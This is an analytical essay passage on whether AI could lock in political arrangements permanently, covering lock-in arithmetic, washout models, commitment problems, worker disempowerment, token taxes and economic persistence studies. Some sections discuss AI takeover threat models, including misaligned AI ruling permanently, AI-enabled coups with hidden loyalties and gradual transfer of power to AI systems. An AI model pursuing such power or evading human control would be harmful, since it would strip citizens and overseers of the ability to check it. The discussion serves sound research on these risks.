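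Rulers might also design their subjects, since most new minds will probably be AI and their makers could choose what those minds want. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who were designed to approve of the regime. Even in a free society, parents and developers could end the progress that comes from young people thinking differently if they gave the next generation their own moral views. People might also modify themselves. A religious zealot could remove his own ability to doubt, and social pressure could lead ordinary people to make some of their convictions unshakeable.

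Other developments would reduce disruption. Once people had invented every major technology, a point called technological maturity, no new invention could upset the balance of power. A single world power would have no foreign rivals, whether it arose by treaty, by growth or by seizing power with AI's help. And if defence became much easier than attack, many separate powers could each keep what they had. MacAskill thought this might happen in space. If nobody could conquer an occupied star system, the first division of the stars could settle their ownership permanently. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, while first come, first served would favour whoever had the most ships.

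MacAskill expected many of these changes to come close together because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research rapidly make AI more capable. A country with a small lead at the start could end up far ahead of the rest. Its leaders would also have good reason to tighten their control, since new weapons and ideologies would threaten them.

MacAskill estimated that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. The first draw from Pólya's urn likewise reduces the variance of the final share of red by a third, without settling which colour will end up ahead. The estimate would also fit a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing.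 The figure, which is MacAskill's judgement and does not come from a model, implies that this century matters a great deal but leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could make its control permanent in stages. MacAskill described the leaders of a world government who would very probably hold power for ten years. They use that decade to make another 20 years very likely, and those 20 years to secure a further 40. He called this shift from short-term to indefinite control "lock-in escape velocity".

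Whether the leaders succeed depends on how their risk of falling changes from one term to the next. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first term:

| Risk in later terms | Chance of lasting 20 terms | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 12% | 0 |
| Halves each term until it reaches 1%, then stays there | 70% | 0 |
| Halves each term without limit | 81% | 81% |

A regime has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if its risks of falling in each future term add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each term, the total never exceeds 20 per cent. If the risk stops falling at 1 per cent, the regime will eventually fall, after another 100 terms on average. Longer terms also help a regime last. At a constant risk of 10 per cent per term, it has a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 terms. Those terms cover 200 years if each lasts ten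 years, but more than ten million years if the first lasts ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before.

The risk of collapse would fall if, in each term, rulers removed its causes faster than new ones appeared. They might replace unreliable officers with loyal AI in one term and extend their own lives in the next, while learning how to build AI that drifts less. Some of the work, such as setting up a system to inspect every military AI, comes mostly at the beginning, so further stability might take little extra effort. Finnveden and colleagues added that a group could secure its position first, then spend the following centuries choosing which values to preserve.

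The arithmetic does not show that the risk would keep halving. Repression may unite a regime's opponents, much as each draw from Page's balancing urn makes the other colour more likely on the next draw. The more completely a single system controls the world, the more a rebel gains by capturing it. And if every copy of the ruling AI shared a flaw, the risk could not fall below the level set by that flaw, however many copies there were. In case the risk does fall, one proposed remedy is to make temporary commitments, which lapse unless people renew them.

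MacAskill thought the point of no return might come before the technology for permanent control exists. If the United States leads in advanced AI and then builds AGI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, the people who wrote its constitution in the eighteenth century will have shaped the far future without having that technology.

### Whether the effects wash out

Many philosophers doubt that anything people do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will make a predictable difference in the distant future. Schwitzgebel extended this doubt to extinction in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, which disputes the longtermist view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. He argued that nobody can justifiably believe that an action available today will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now, partly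 because we cannot tell which actions make good effects at that distance more likely. This counts against the most ambitious versions of the lock-in argument, but not against the claim that an early AI regime could last 300 years, which is long enough to matter for most people's purposes.

Christian Tarsney built a model of how such effects fade. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considered someone who tries to move the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. Random events can cancel the difference in two ways. The world may fall out of the better state, or it may reach that state later without any help. If *r* is the expected number of such events per year, the chance that the difference survives for *t* years is

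*e*^(−*rt*)

At a rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance is 37 per cent after a century and about one in 22,000 after a thousand years.

Tarsney applied the model to a philanthropist with $1 million to spend. Spending it on public health would buy about 10,000 healthy years of life. Spending it on preventing human extinction would, on a deliberately low estimate, raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. If civilisation stays on Earth at its present size, preventing extinction is the better choice only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event in 83 million years. If people settle other stars, so that more and more lives are at stake, the threshold rises to about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. With a more generous estimate of what the money achieves, and a future civilisation 100 times as valuable as today's, preventing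 extinction would be the better choice even if people stayed on Earth and a cancelling event happened once in 170 years.

These thresholds apply to extinction. Tarsney suspected that the effects of reforming institutions and values would fade faster, because later generations can more easily undo such reforms, or achieve them anyway if the first attempt fails. Tarsney did not estimate a rate.

MacAskill answers, in Tarsney's terms, that AGI could make *r* far smaller than it has ever been. Lock-in escape velocity describes a rate that keeps falling. But a lasting difference requires both possible worlds to stay as they are. The first of the two imaginary countries from the start of this account might use AGI to protect its inspectorate forever. If the second founded an equally strong inspectorate 50 years later, the difference between them would disappear even though the first had not changed.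 A stronger example is two rival powers that could each entrench themselves, because whichever did so first would keep the other out.

Uncertainty about the rate also supports MacAskill's argument. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year. A difference would then have a 45 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, because it would very probably survive at the lower rate. Using the average rate, about half a per cent, would wrongly give a chance of 0.6 per cent. As Tarsney noted, the longer a difference has lasted, the more likely it is that the rate is low. Someone who expects most early arrangements to disappear should therefore still take seriously the possibility that one could last a very long time, unless they consider low rates extremely improbable. If they do, the case for trying to influence the far future depends on tiny chances of enormous benefits,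 which Tarsney was uneasy about relying on.

MacAskill also accused some sceptics of inconsistency. Many who expect other effects to fade over time still want to prevent an AI takeover. But an AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so their concern is what kind of civilisation there will be rather than whether there will be one. MacAskill argued that anyone who thinks this is worth influencing has little reason to dismiss the question of whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world.

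### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same place

Early differences would also disappear if everyone who thought hard enough about what is good reached the same answer. Finnveden and colleagues took this possibility seriously. If anyone who reasons well can discover some moral truths, institutions that encourage philosophy might all end up behaving alike, whatever values they started with. In that case, they conceded, many different sets of values could be stabilised only in institutions that refused to pursue certain questions.

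In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubted that most people would come to agree on what is good and want to promote it, even in reasonably favourable conditions. They rejected the extent of present moral agreement and past moral progress as reasons for optimism. Present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement. People who all support free elections today may do so because they need one another's cooperation, and a ruler served entirely by AI might no longer need it.

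Convergence also requires powerful people to reflect on their values. MacAskill pointed out that a dictator need never hear an opposing argument. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) agreed that values could become locked in, but thought concern for the distant future was unlikely to be among them while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. Their argument gives reason to doubt that good values will be the ones that last.

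Even complete moral agreement would not settle who holds power. Two governments could both come to value their citizens' welfare above everything else, while only one lets its citizens remove it from office.

### Whether self-modification and competition would bring change

In all of MacAskill's examples, self-modification makes beliefs more permanent, because a person who chooses an unshakeable belief will usually also choose to keep it. But self-modification could also make the world less stable. People who can rewrite their own preferences could change faster than any earlier generation, and those who fixed their beliefs might then lose out to rivals who kept adapting.

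That asymmetry has some force. Someone who remains open to change may one day decide to become fixed, and will then not want to reverse the decision. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argued that a society with a constant yearly chance of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the society has a 63 per cent chance of entering one within a thousand years. In terms of the Ergodic Theorem, they were denying that every state can be left.

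Competition could still eliminate people or states that stop changing. Finnveden and colleagues replied that AI systems might be equally good at gathering resources and winning wars whatever their final aims, in which case fixed values would be no handicap. They added that an actor that already dominated the world could suppress its competitors. The first reply is a conjecture about AI systems that do not exist yet, and the second applies only once one actor has won. While several powers remain in serious competition and attackers can still succeed, self-modification might well speed up change.

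### The assumption that AI can be aligned

All these scenarios except an AI takeover require systems that reliably do what their makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues replied that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and its values could differ slightly from its makers'. A dominant institution could also ban unsafe rivals, so its own systems could be slow, expensive and thoroughly inspected.

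The last of these advantages depends on already being dominant. An institution that dominates the world can spend years inspecting its AI, but companies or countries still racing for dominance may not have the time. They might have to rely on AI they do not fully understand to reach a position where they could examine it properly.

Finnveden and colleagues thought that if alignment fails, misaligned AI would probably rule, and ordinary politics would not return. Its rule could also be permanent, but it would not preserve earlier arrangements, and neither the inspectorate nor the developer would hold power. They gave less attention to the possibility that AI remains somewhat unreliable and people keep it in check with audits, passwords and human staff. Governments would then still depend on people who can refuse orders or change sides, and early arrangements would be about as easy to overturn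 as they are now.

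## The argument that order decides who holds power

Rulers have to keep the people they depend on reasonably content if those people can refuse orders or change sides. Much of the case for building institutions before transformative AI arrives rests on the worry that this dependence will end. Ordinary people can bargain for laws that protect them as long as employers, tax offices and armies need them. If AI takes over their work, they may have little left to bargain with, and employers and governments may have little reason to keep the promises they made when they needed that work.

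### What a promise is worth

Suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year. By striking, protesting and refusing to serve in the army, its citizens can secure 60 of them today. Once the country no longer needs their labour, they will be able to secure only 20. The companies and officials who control the AI promise to pay them 50 a year after that point. Even if the promise is sincere, the companies and officials will then be able to keep an extra 30 units by paying only 20, and the citizens will have no way to collect the difference. A citizen who foresees this should treat the promise of 50 as worth only 20.

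This commitment problem can hurt the stronger side too. Citizens who expect to end up with 20 have reason to obstruct AI while they still can, even if AI would produce enough to leave everyone better off.

An institution could make the promise of 50 units a year believable if citizens build it while they are strong and it can still enforce the promise once they are weak. Let *q* be the chance that the institution survives the shift in power, and suppose that citizens get 20 units a year if it does not. Building it before the shift gives them an expected 20 + 30*q* units a year. If they wait until after the shift, they get 20, because the other side no longer has to agree to anything.

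Acting early is therefore worth 30*q* units a year. That is 15 if the institution has an even chance of surviving, and nothing if it is certain to fall. For example, a wage agreement that only a strike could enforce would be worthless, because strikes lose their force just when workers need the agreement. But even a fragile institution may be worth a sacrifice. If citizens had to give up 10 units this year to get it, they would on average gain more than that in a single year under the new conditions if *q* were above one third.

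### Shifts in power between countries and within them

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight even when they know that war destroys things they could have divided instead. One of his answers is a commitment problem.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields one unit of income a year. Both value each year's income at 10 per cent less than the previous year's, so the territory is worth ten units in all. The declining state would win a war 70 per cent of the time this year but only 30 per cent from next year on, and war would cost each side two units. For the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 units. Fighting next year would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 unit, so the rising state will not need to offer it more than 1 unit then. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's income, peace is worth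 only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 units to the declining state, so it attacks now.

War leaves the declining state with an expected five units and the rising one with one. Both would have done better with a permanent 60–40 split, worth six units and four, but nobody can make the rising state honour it next year. In general, the declining state attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is what a war costs the declining state, and *δ* is the weight of each year's income relative to the year before (0.9 in the example). The more the states care about the future, the smaller the shift in power that is enough to cause a war.

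The declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon thought this was one reason German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914, as they watched Russia's army grow. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has it.

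Fearon also described a way out, in which the rising side gives away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals gain some too. A developer could do something similar by putting part of its computing power under public control.

In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) applied the idea within countries. They asked why elites who feared a revolution gave people the vote instead of money. They distinguished de jure power, which political institutions assign, from de facto power, which comes from what a group can do by force. In much of nineteenth-century Europe the elite had nearly all the de jure power, but crowds could occasionally threaten a revolution. Such threats are hard to organise and seldom last. An elite could buy off a crowd, but nobody would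 expect it to keep paying once the threat had passed. The vote made the concession believable because it gave future decisions to the people who would benefit from them. The British prime minister Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

People want institutions such as the vote because they expect to become weaker. If they expected to stay as strong as they are, they would not need these institutions. The best time to demand them is therefore when people's power is high but about to decline, and many writers on AI think workers are in that position now.

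An elite might still take the vote back once the danger had passed. Acemoglu and Robinson answered that overthrowing a democracy is hard because political parties and trade unions grow up around it and will fight to keep it. A majority that gains more control over the army also gains de facto power. AI could weaken each of these defences. A union whose members have no jobs cannot strike, and an army of machines may obey whoever controls its software. Unlike the crowds of the nineteenth century, people whom AI had replaced might have no hope of becoming strong again, so they would need the vote more and find it harder to defend.

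### Three accounts of how people could lose power

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compared AI with oil. They argued that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power. A government that lives on oil needs its citizens' taxes less, so it has less reason to pay for schools that would make them productive. Drago and Laine expected AI that replaces workers to have the same effect more strongly, because AI does not run out and could also replace the people who staff the state. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. *The Intelligence Curse* treats a shift towards a budget like Saudi Arabia's, with the revenue coming from AI companies instead of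 oil, as the sign that the curse is taking hold.

Power would then belong to whoever owns or taxes the AI. Drago and Laine doubted that new institutions could prevent this on their own, since the same incentives would weaken them. They wanted ordinary people to own and control AI before their work lost its value. Developers would build tools that make workers more productive instead of redundant, which would give more people time to acquire skills, data and a stake in the AI economy. Meanwhile, governments would reform campaign finance, speed up courts and legislatures, and forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards. Defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI would also be needed early, because a disaster might persuade the public to let a few people control all advanced AI.

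*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seeking it. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because both depend on human labour and judgement. About 60 per cent of US output goes to pay for labour. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that does not, and states face similar pressure from foreign rivals. Each replacement of a person with AI may be sensible by itself, but together they remove the officials, soldiers and judges who could have refused an order.

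Elections and oversight boards could continue throughout. Politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is, and anyone reviewing an AI's decision might need another AI to understand it. The inspectorate in the first of the two imaginary countries might still sign every approval without being able to judge any of them. The developer would not necessarily gain the power the inspectors lost. Kulveit and colleagues thought a great deal of power might effectively pass to AI systems, leaving no human in charge.

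"Gradual Disempowerment" called for work on measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control and keeping whole social systems aligned with people's interests. It said that all four were necessary and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence. Measurement should arguably come first, because when influence is lost slowly, there is no obvious moment to act. For example, a law that limited delegation to AI would need a trigger, such as AI making a certain share of major corporate decisions.

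A coup would shift power much faster. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group seize a state without the many soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have needed in the past. The AI would only have to do the work of the people able to stop the coup, so this could happen without mass unemployment. Safeguards would have to be in place before armies and government agencies came to depend on AI. They include rules that make AI systems obey the law rather than one individual, control shared by several people, and independent checks for hidden loyalties. A parliament could not add missing safeguards after a coup, because whoever had taken over could ignore it.

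### Legislating before the incentive disappears

One explicit call to act first concerns tax law. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) proposed a surcharge on the use of AI models. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and developers commonly bill customers by the token. At a rate of 10 per cent, a developer would owe ten cents on each dollar's worth of tokens. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to produce something else. The revenue would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

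Irwin and colleagues feared that states drawing their revenue from AI would lose their incentive to look after citizens. They therefore argued that parliaments should pass the tax law "preemptively before governments lose all incentives to do so", although the tax could start later, once AI produces transformative growth.

A formula that they took from the economists Korinek and Lockwood shows how far the state's dependence on workers could fall. If capital receives a share *α* of national income, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxation, the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, is

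(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

With *ε* at 0.5, this maximum is 46 per cent of output when capital receives 40 per cent of income, but less than 10 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

The timing makes sense as an answer to the commitment problem, because the legislators making the decision would still depend on wage-earners. But a tax that doesn't take effect for years is easy to repeal before anyone has paid it, so its value depends on *q*, as with any other promise. It would also give citizens money but not power, since a state funded by token taxes would need their work as little as one funded by oil. Kulveit and colleagues warned that this kind of redistribution gives the state leverage over the people it pays. Drago and Laine suggested a public fund that must pay a set percentage directly to citizens, which would give people a firmer claim if no government could easily change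 the rule.

A token tax would also be hard to enforce. Tax inspectors cannot yet reliably verify token counts without access to the developers' systems. Companies that run open models on their own machines could avoid the tax. The United States or China might also block it. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues hoped that countries acting together could resist such pressure.

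### Which transformation comes first

AI may have other effects before it replaces workers. *The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, 2025) describes three possible trajectories, and argues that the order of AI's effects is uncertain and that preparations should depend on that order.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has little effect on society until a breakthrough lets it improve very rapidly. AGI then arrives in a world whose governments and courts look much as they do now. Preparation would focus on getting AI to do safety research, and perhaps on an agreement to slow down the critical period. Many other problems could wait until superintelligent AI could help solve them. Citizens would lose their bargaining power late and quickly, and might see no reason to use it in time. After that, only institutions that already existed could protect them.

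In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up growth and research in many fields. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents about as capable as themselves, while the number of billionaires grows and many workers lose their jobs. By the time AGI arrives, different groups may hold power than do today, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. Forethought suggested preparing legal and technical frameworks for such agents and helping liberal governments stay relevant. Citizens would have a warning on this trajectory, but they might already have lost some of their power when it came.

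On the "epistemics first" trajectory, AI improves how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it can do most of their work. People could then understand their situation better than anyone can today, and might reach agreements that are now too complicated. Forethought recommended preparing for ambitious coordination and guarding against AI assistants that mislead large numbers of people. If the tools were trustworthy, this trajectory would offer the best chance of solving the commitment problem, because people could see the shift in power coming while they could still respond.

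Forethought replied that anyone who dismisses all this as a distraction from AGI is in effect assuming the silent explosion. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so weaker AI will probably change a good deal first. Only people alive before the first transformation can shape it, while later people can work on later ones with more help from AI.

Forethought also thought the order could be changed. Funders and developers could put more effort into tools for coordination and for automating safety work than into the research that leads most directly to superintelligence, and try to speed up the adoption of some technologies and slow that of others. This would work only if the order is not yet settled. It might also require restraint from the companies that expect to gain most from a different order, and their promises to hold back would raise their own commitment problem.

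Drago and Laine were less hopeful. They expected AI to replace workers before it did much to improve coordination, and did not want to rely on the reverse happening. Neither forecast is well established, and Forethought was more confident that the order matters than about which order is likely.

### Whether citizens would really be powerless

People can have power without doing paid work. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet politicians in most democracies compete for their votes. Oil states also differ greatly in how they treat their people, although none depends much on taxing them. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and neither had changed its autocratic ruler since the 1970s.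 In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog traced generous welfare to rulers' fear of revolt, which can persist even if the state does not need people's labour.

Drago and Laine replied that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. If they are right about drones, automating armies and police matters more than job losses. As long as people staff those forces, citizens without work might still secure much more than 20 units. The outcome would depend mostly on whether machines replace soldiers before or after citizens have firm legal control over whoever commands the machines.

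Growth also makes the figure of 20 less alarming. If AI raised the country's income to 1,000 units, a fifth would be 200, more than three times what citizens have in the example today. Drago and Laine agreed that abundance would reduce the harm. But they did not trust any arrangement in which people live well but have no power, because nothing would oblige the powerful to continue it.

A harder objection is that institutions may exist only on paper. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, and its citizens have benefited greatly from the revenue. This fits the claim that order matters, though statistical comparisons of many oil states provide a better test. But Norway has always needed Norwegians to run its institutions. A government with AI officials could cut an inspectorate's budget, appoint friendly judges, or leave the institutions intact and ignore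 them. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly noted that an elite might corrupt political parties or use its control of the economy to limit what a democracy can do. AGI that enforced a constitution might prevent this, but it would act for whoever wrote the constitution.

This objection lowers *q*, but not to zero. An institution can be worth having early even if it can later be dismantled. By making a seizure of power slower and more visible, it can give citizens and officials more time to resist while they still have some strength. It would be useless only if its opponents could remove or bypass it with almost no difficulty, which depends on who controls the courts, the budget and the armed forces when the shift happens.

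AI might also give citizens more power. Drago and Laine imagined systems that could trace which companies lobbied for a bill and what they changed in it, audit confidential records without revealing them, and help large groups reach agreements that would now take too long. Forethought likewise counts wider participation and better oversight among AI's possible early effects. An inspectorate that could never hire enough engineers might use AI to examine a developer's systems. If such tools let citizens secure 70 units after the change, those who had given up 10 units to guarantee themselves 50 would have done so needlessly.

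But companies and governments can use the same tools, and they usually start with more data and computing power. An inspectorate that rents its AI from the developer it inspects gains little independence. It would be better placed if it had secured its own computing power, and the right to test the developer's models, while the developer still needed its approval.

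## How long early institutions have lasted

An early AI inspectorate protects citizens only if it, or something it leaves behind, survives until they need it. Nobody can yet observe how often that happens with AI. But economists have compared places where past governments set up an institution with places where they didn't, to see whether a difference remains centuries later. In *Persistence studies*, Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022) counted 75 such articles in ten leading economics journals between 2001 and 2020, including only those that traced an outcome to a permanent feature of a place or to an event at least 100 years earlier.

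### How a persistence study works

Suppose that in 2130 an economist finds that the imaginary country with the early inspectorate still controls its developers better than the other one. The inspectorate might be the reason, or the country might always have had stronger courts, which led it to create the inspectorate and would have restrained developers anyway. To tell these explanations apart, the economist needs a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the later outcome decided which places got the institution. A boundary that officials drew between similar villages can provide one.

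Even a convincing natural experiment doesn't show how an early institution's effect lasted to the present. If the institution closed long ago, something else must have carried its influence, such as roads, property titles or habits that parents taught their children. To tell these explanations apart, some researchers compare immigrants' children who all grew up in the same country. If the children differ according to where their parents came from, their families probably passed on the difference, since the children didn't grow up with the roads and courts of their parents' home countries.

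### Forced labour in the Andes

In 1573 the Spanish government began requiring more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send one-seventh of their men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. This system of forced labour, the mita, lasted until 1812. Communities outside the mita's boundary were exempt. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, asked whether people inside the boundary are still poorer than those outside it.

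Spanish officials chose communities near the mines and high in the mountains, so much of the boundary follows a steep edge of the Andes, where life differs on the two sides for reasons other than the mita. Dell used only a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and the share of indigenous households were about the same on both sides. Tax rates there in 1572, the year before the mita began, were also similar, which suggests officials thought both sides were about equally able to pay.

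In simplified form, Dell estimated

*outcome* = *α* + *γM* + *f*(*location*) + *other controls* + *error*

where *M* is 1 for a district inside the boundary and 0 for one outside. The function *f* captures whatever changes gradually across the map, such as distance from markets. That leaves *γ* to measure the sudden jump at the boundary.

In 2001, households in former mita districts consumed about 25 per cent less than those just outside. Stunted growth was also about six percentage points more common among children aged six to nine, in a region where 40 per cent of children that age were stunted. The evidence on stunting is stronger. Dell had consumption data for at most 1,478 households in 71 districts, and the estimate lost statistical significance under the most flexible controls for location, although it stayed about as large. The data on height covered up to 158,848 children in 289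 districts, and 11 of the 12 main estimates were significant.

In Dell's explanation, the Spanish state discouraged large estates in mita districts because landowners would have competed with the mines for workers, and it promoted communal ownership instead. Large estates developed outside the boundary. Their owners had secure titles and political connections, and lobbied successfully for roads. Inside the boundary, the Peruvian government abolished communal ownership soon after the mita ended, but did not give peasants titles they could enforce. Land seizures and rebellions followed. Former mita districts still have poorer road connections and more subsistence farming.

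Selective migration could explain part of the gap. Many people fled the mita, and if the strongest or most skilled were more likely to leave, some of today's difference may come from who left rather than from what the mita did to those who stayed. Dell lacked the data to settle this.

By 2001 the Spanish officials and the mita were gone, and Peru had broken up the large estates in the 1970s, but the effects on living standards had outlasted everyone who held power under the old system. An early AI arrangement could likewise have lasting effects without giving anyone lasting control. The leading developer could be long gone while the data centres, contracts and property rules of its time still affected who was poor. The direction of the mita's effect would also have been hard to foresee in 1573. Spanish authorities thought that protecting access to communal land would help prevent population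 collapse, yet Dell concluded that large landowners, whatever their motives, had shielded people from a more exploitative state.

### Colonial institutions and the dispute over settler deaths

Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson made a much broader claim in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), the most cited of the 75 articles. They argued that Europeans built institutions that protected property where they could settle in large numbers, and institutions that extracted wealth where disease killed too many of them. These institutions outlived colonial rule and, in their account, explain much of the difference in income among 64 former colonies in 1995.

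Death rates among early settlers can serve the same purpose as Dell's boundary only if they affect present incomes through institutions alone. If the diseases that killed settlers, such as malaria, still make workers ill, the estimated effect of institutions will include the harm those diseases do.

The death rates are also in dispute. In 2012 the economist David Albouy objected that the figures for 36 of the 64 countries came from other countries, and that the data mixed soldiers on campaign with labourers and bishops. After he allowed for these problems, the link between settler deaths and institutions was no longer reliable. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of their sample, and that their result held when they limited the influence of extreme death rates.

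Another difficulty is that institutions change, so their present quality is an imperfect measure of what it was during the centuries that made countries rich or poor. Voth (2020) reports in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* that one proposed correction for this reduces the study's main estimate by 45 per cent. Some effect might well remain, but its size is very uncertain.

### What an effect of 0.11 means

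*Persistence* (Sevilla, 2021) reanalysed seven studies of how past events influence later outcomes, covering subjects such as the African slave trade, the use of the plough and medieval pogroms in Germany. Across all seven, a difference of one standard deviation in the past event went with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the later outcome. Much of that association may reflect common causes. In the five studies that used natural experiments, the pooled effect was 0.11.

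A reform that raised a country's institutions by one standard deviation would move it from the middle of the world ranking to about the top sixth. With an effect of 0.11, the later outcome would move from the middle to about the 54th percentile. The country would do better than an otherwise similar one without the reform about 53 times in 100. Differences in the original event would explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in outcomes (0.11² ≈ 0.012).

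Anyone hoping to steer the distant future would therefore change the odds only slightly, and other influences would determine most of the result. Even so, a small improvement could be worth a great deal if it reached millions of people in every generation.

The figure of 0.11 is also less certain than its small margin of error (0.02) suggests. Sevilla, who called the pooling naive, weighted the five studies by precision, and two of them supply about 99 per cent of the weight. One links the slave trade to lower trust in Africa today. The other is Sevilla's own extension of a study of Italian cities, in which those that governed themselves in the Middle Ages were more likely to win a gold medal for resisting fascism in 1943–45. The remaining three estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

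The 0.11 figure also doesn't show how quickly effects fade, which Tarsney's model of washout requires. Sevilla found no clear relation between an effect's size and the time that had passed, but one would be hard to detect from seven very different studies. A researcher would need to measure the same outcome in the same places several times. The Italian study comes closest, since the link with medieval self-government was significant for the 1940s but not for the 2000s. This is only weak evidence of fading, because the study used different outcomes for the two periods.

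### When neighbours resemble one another

The most serious statistical criticism comes from the economist Morgan Kelly. Neighbouring places tend to share soil, climate, religion and trade, so 100 neighbouring villages may provide little more information than ten villages far apart. Standard tests that treat them as 100 independent cases will greatly overstate the certainty of their results. Broad geographic trends cause a similar problem. Many things vary between northern and southern Italy, and any two of them will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

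In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) gave each of 250 imaginary towns two random values. They generated the two values separately, but made each one similar in nearby towns. A common test that ignores location found a significant relationship between the two values 38 per cent of the time, whereas a sound test would find one about 5 per cent of the time.

Kelly's earlier paper on 25 studies, *Understanding Persistence*, found that effects typically shrank by more than half after basic checks for trends. Conley and Kelly then retested one leading result from each of 30 studies. The table gives some of their *p*-values, the probability of a result at least as strong if the past event had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

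| Past event and later outcome | Original method | With simple trends added | With full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Settler deaths and property rights | under 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Slave trade and trust in neighbours | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Protestantism and literacy in Germany | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Medieval pogroms and Nazi votes | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
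| Spanish Inquisition and income | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 per cent level: the link between the Inquisition and lower incomes, and the link between trust and folk tales in which tricksters are punished. The Inquisition result was not significant under a second, more cautious method. The result on trust in Africa, which supplies most of the weight in Sevilla's pooled effect, disappeared once Conley and Kelly corrected for location and allowed for differences between three regions of West Africa.

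Voth, a co-author of the study of pogroms, had objected to an earlier version of this criticism because Kelly had tested the simplest calculation in each paper, although most papers went on to add controls for geography. In the study of Protestantism, random noise outperformed the real variable 56 per cent of the time in the simplest calculation but only 1 per cent in the fullest. Conley and Kelly have since met this objection by starting from calculations with full controls, and most results still failed.

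Voth's other complaint, that Kelly had tested only one of several outcomes in the study of pogroms, still applies to the newer paper, which again uses Nazi votes and not, for example, attacks on synagogues. For Peru, it tests household consumption but not stunting, for which Dell had much more data. The stunting result is therefore the best evidence here that an early institution can affect people two centuries after it ends, although it has not yet been tested in the same way.

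A *p*-value of 0.19 is compatible with a large effect of history, a small one or none. Conley and Kelly wrote that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand" whether the past matters as much as proponents believe.

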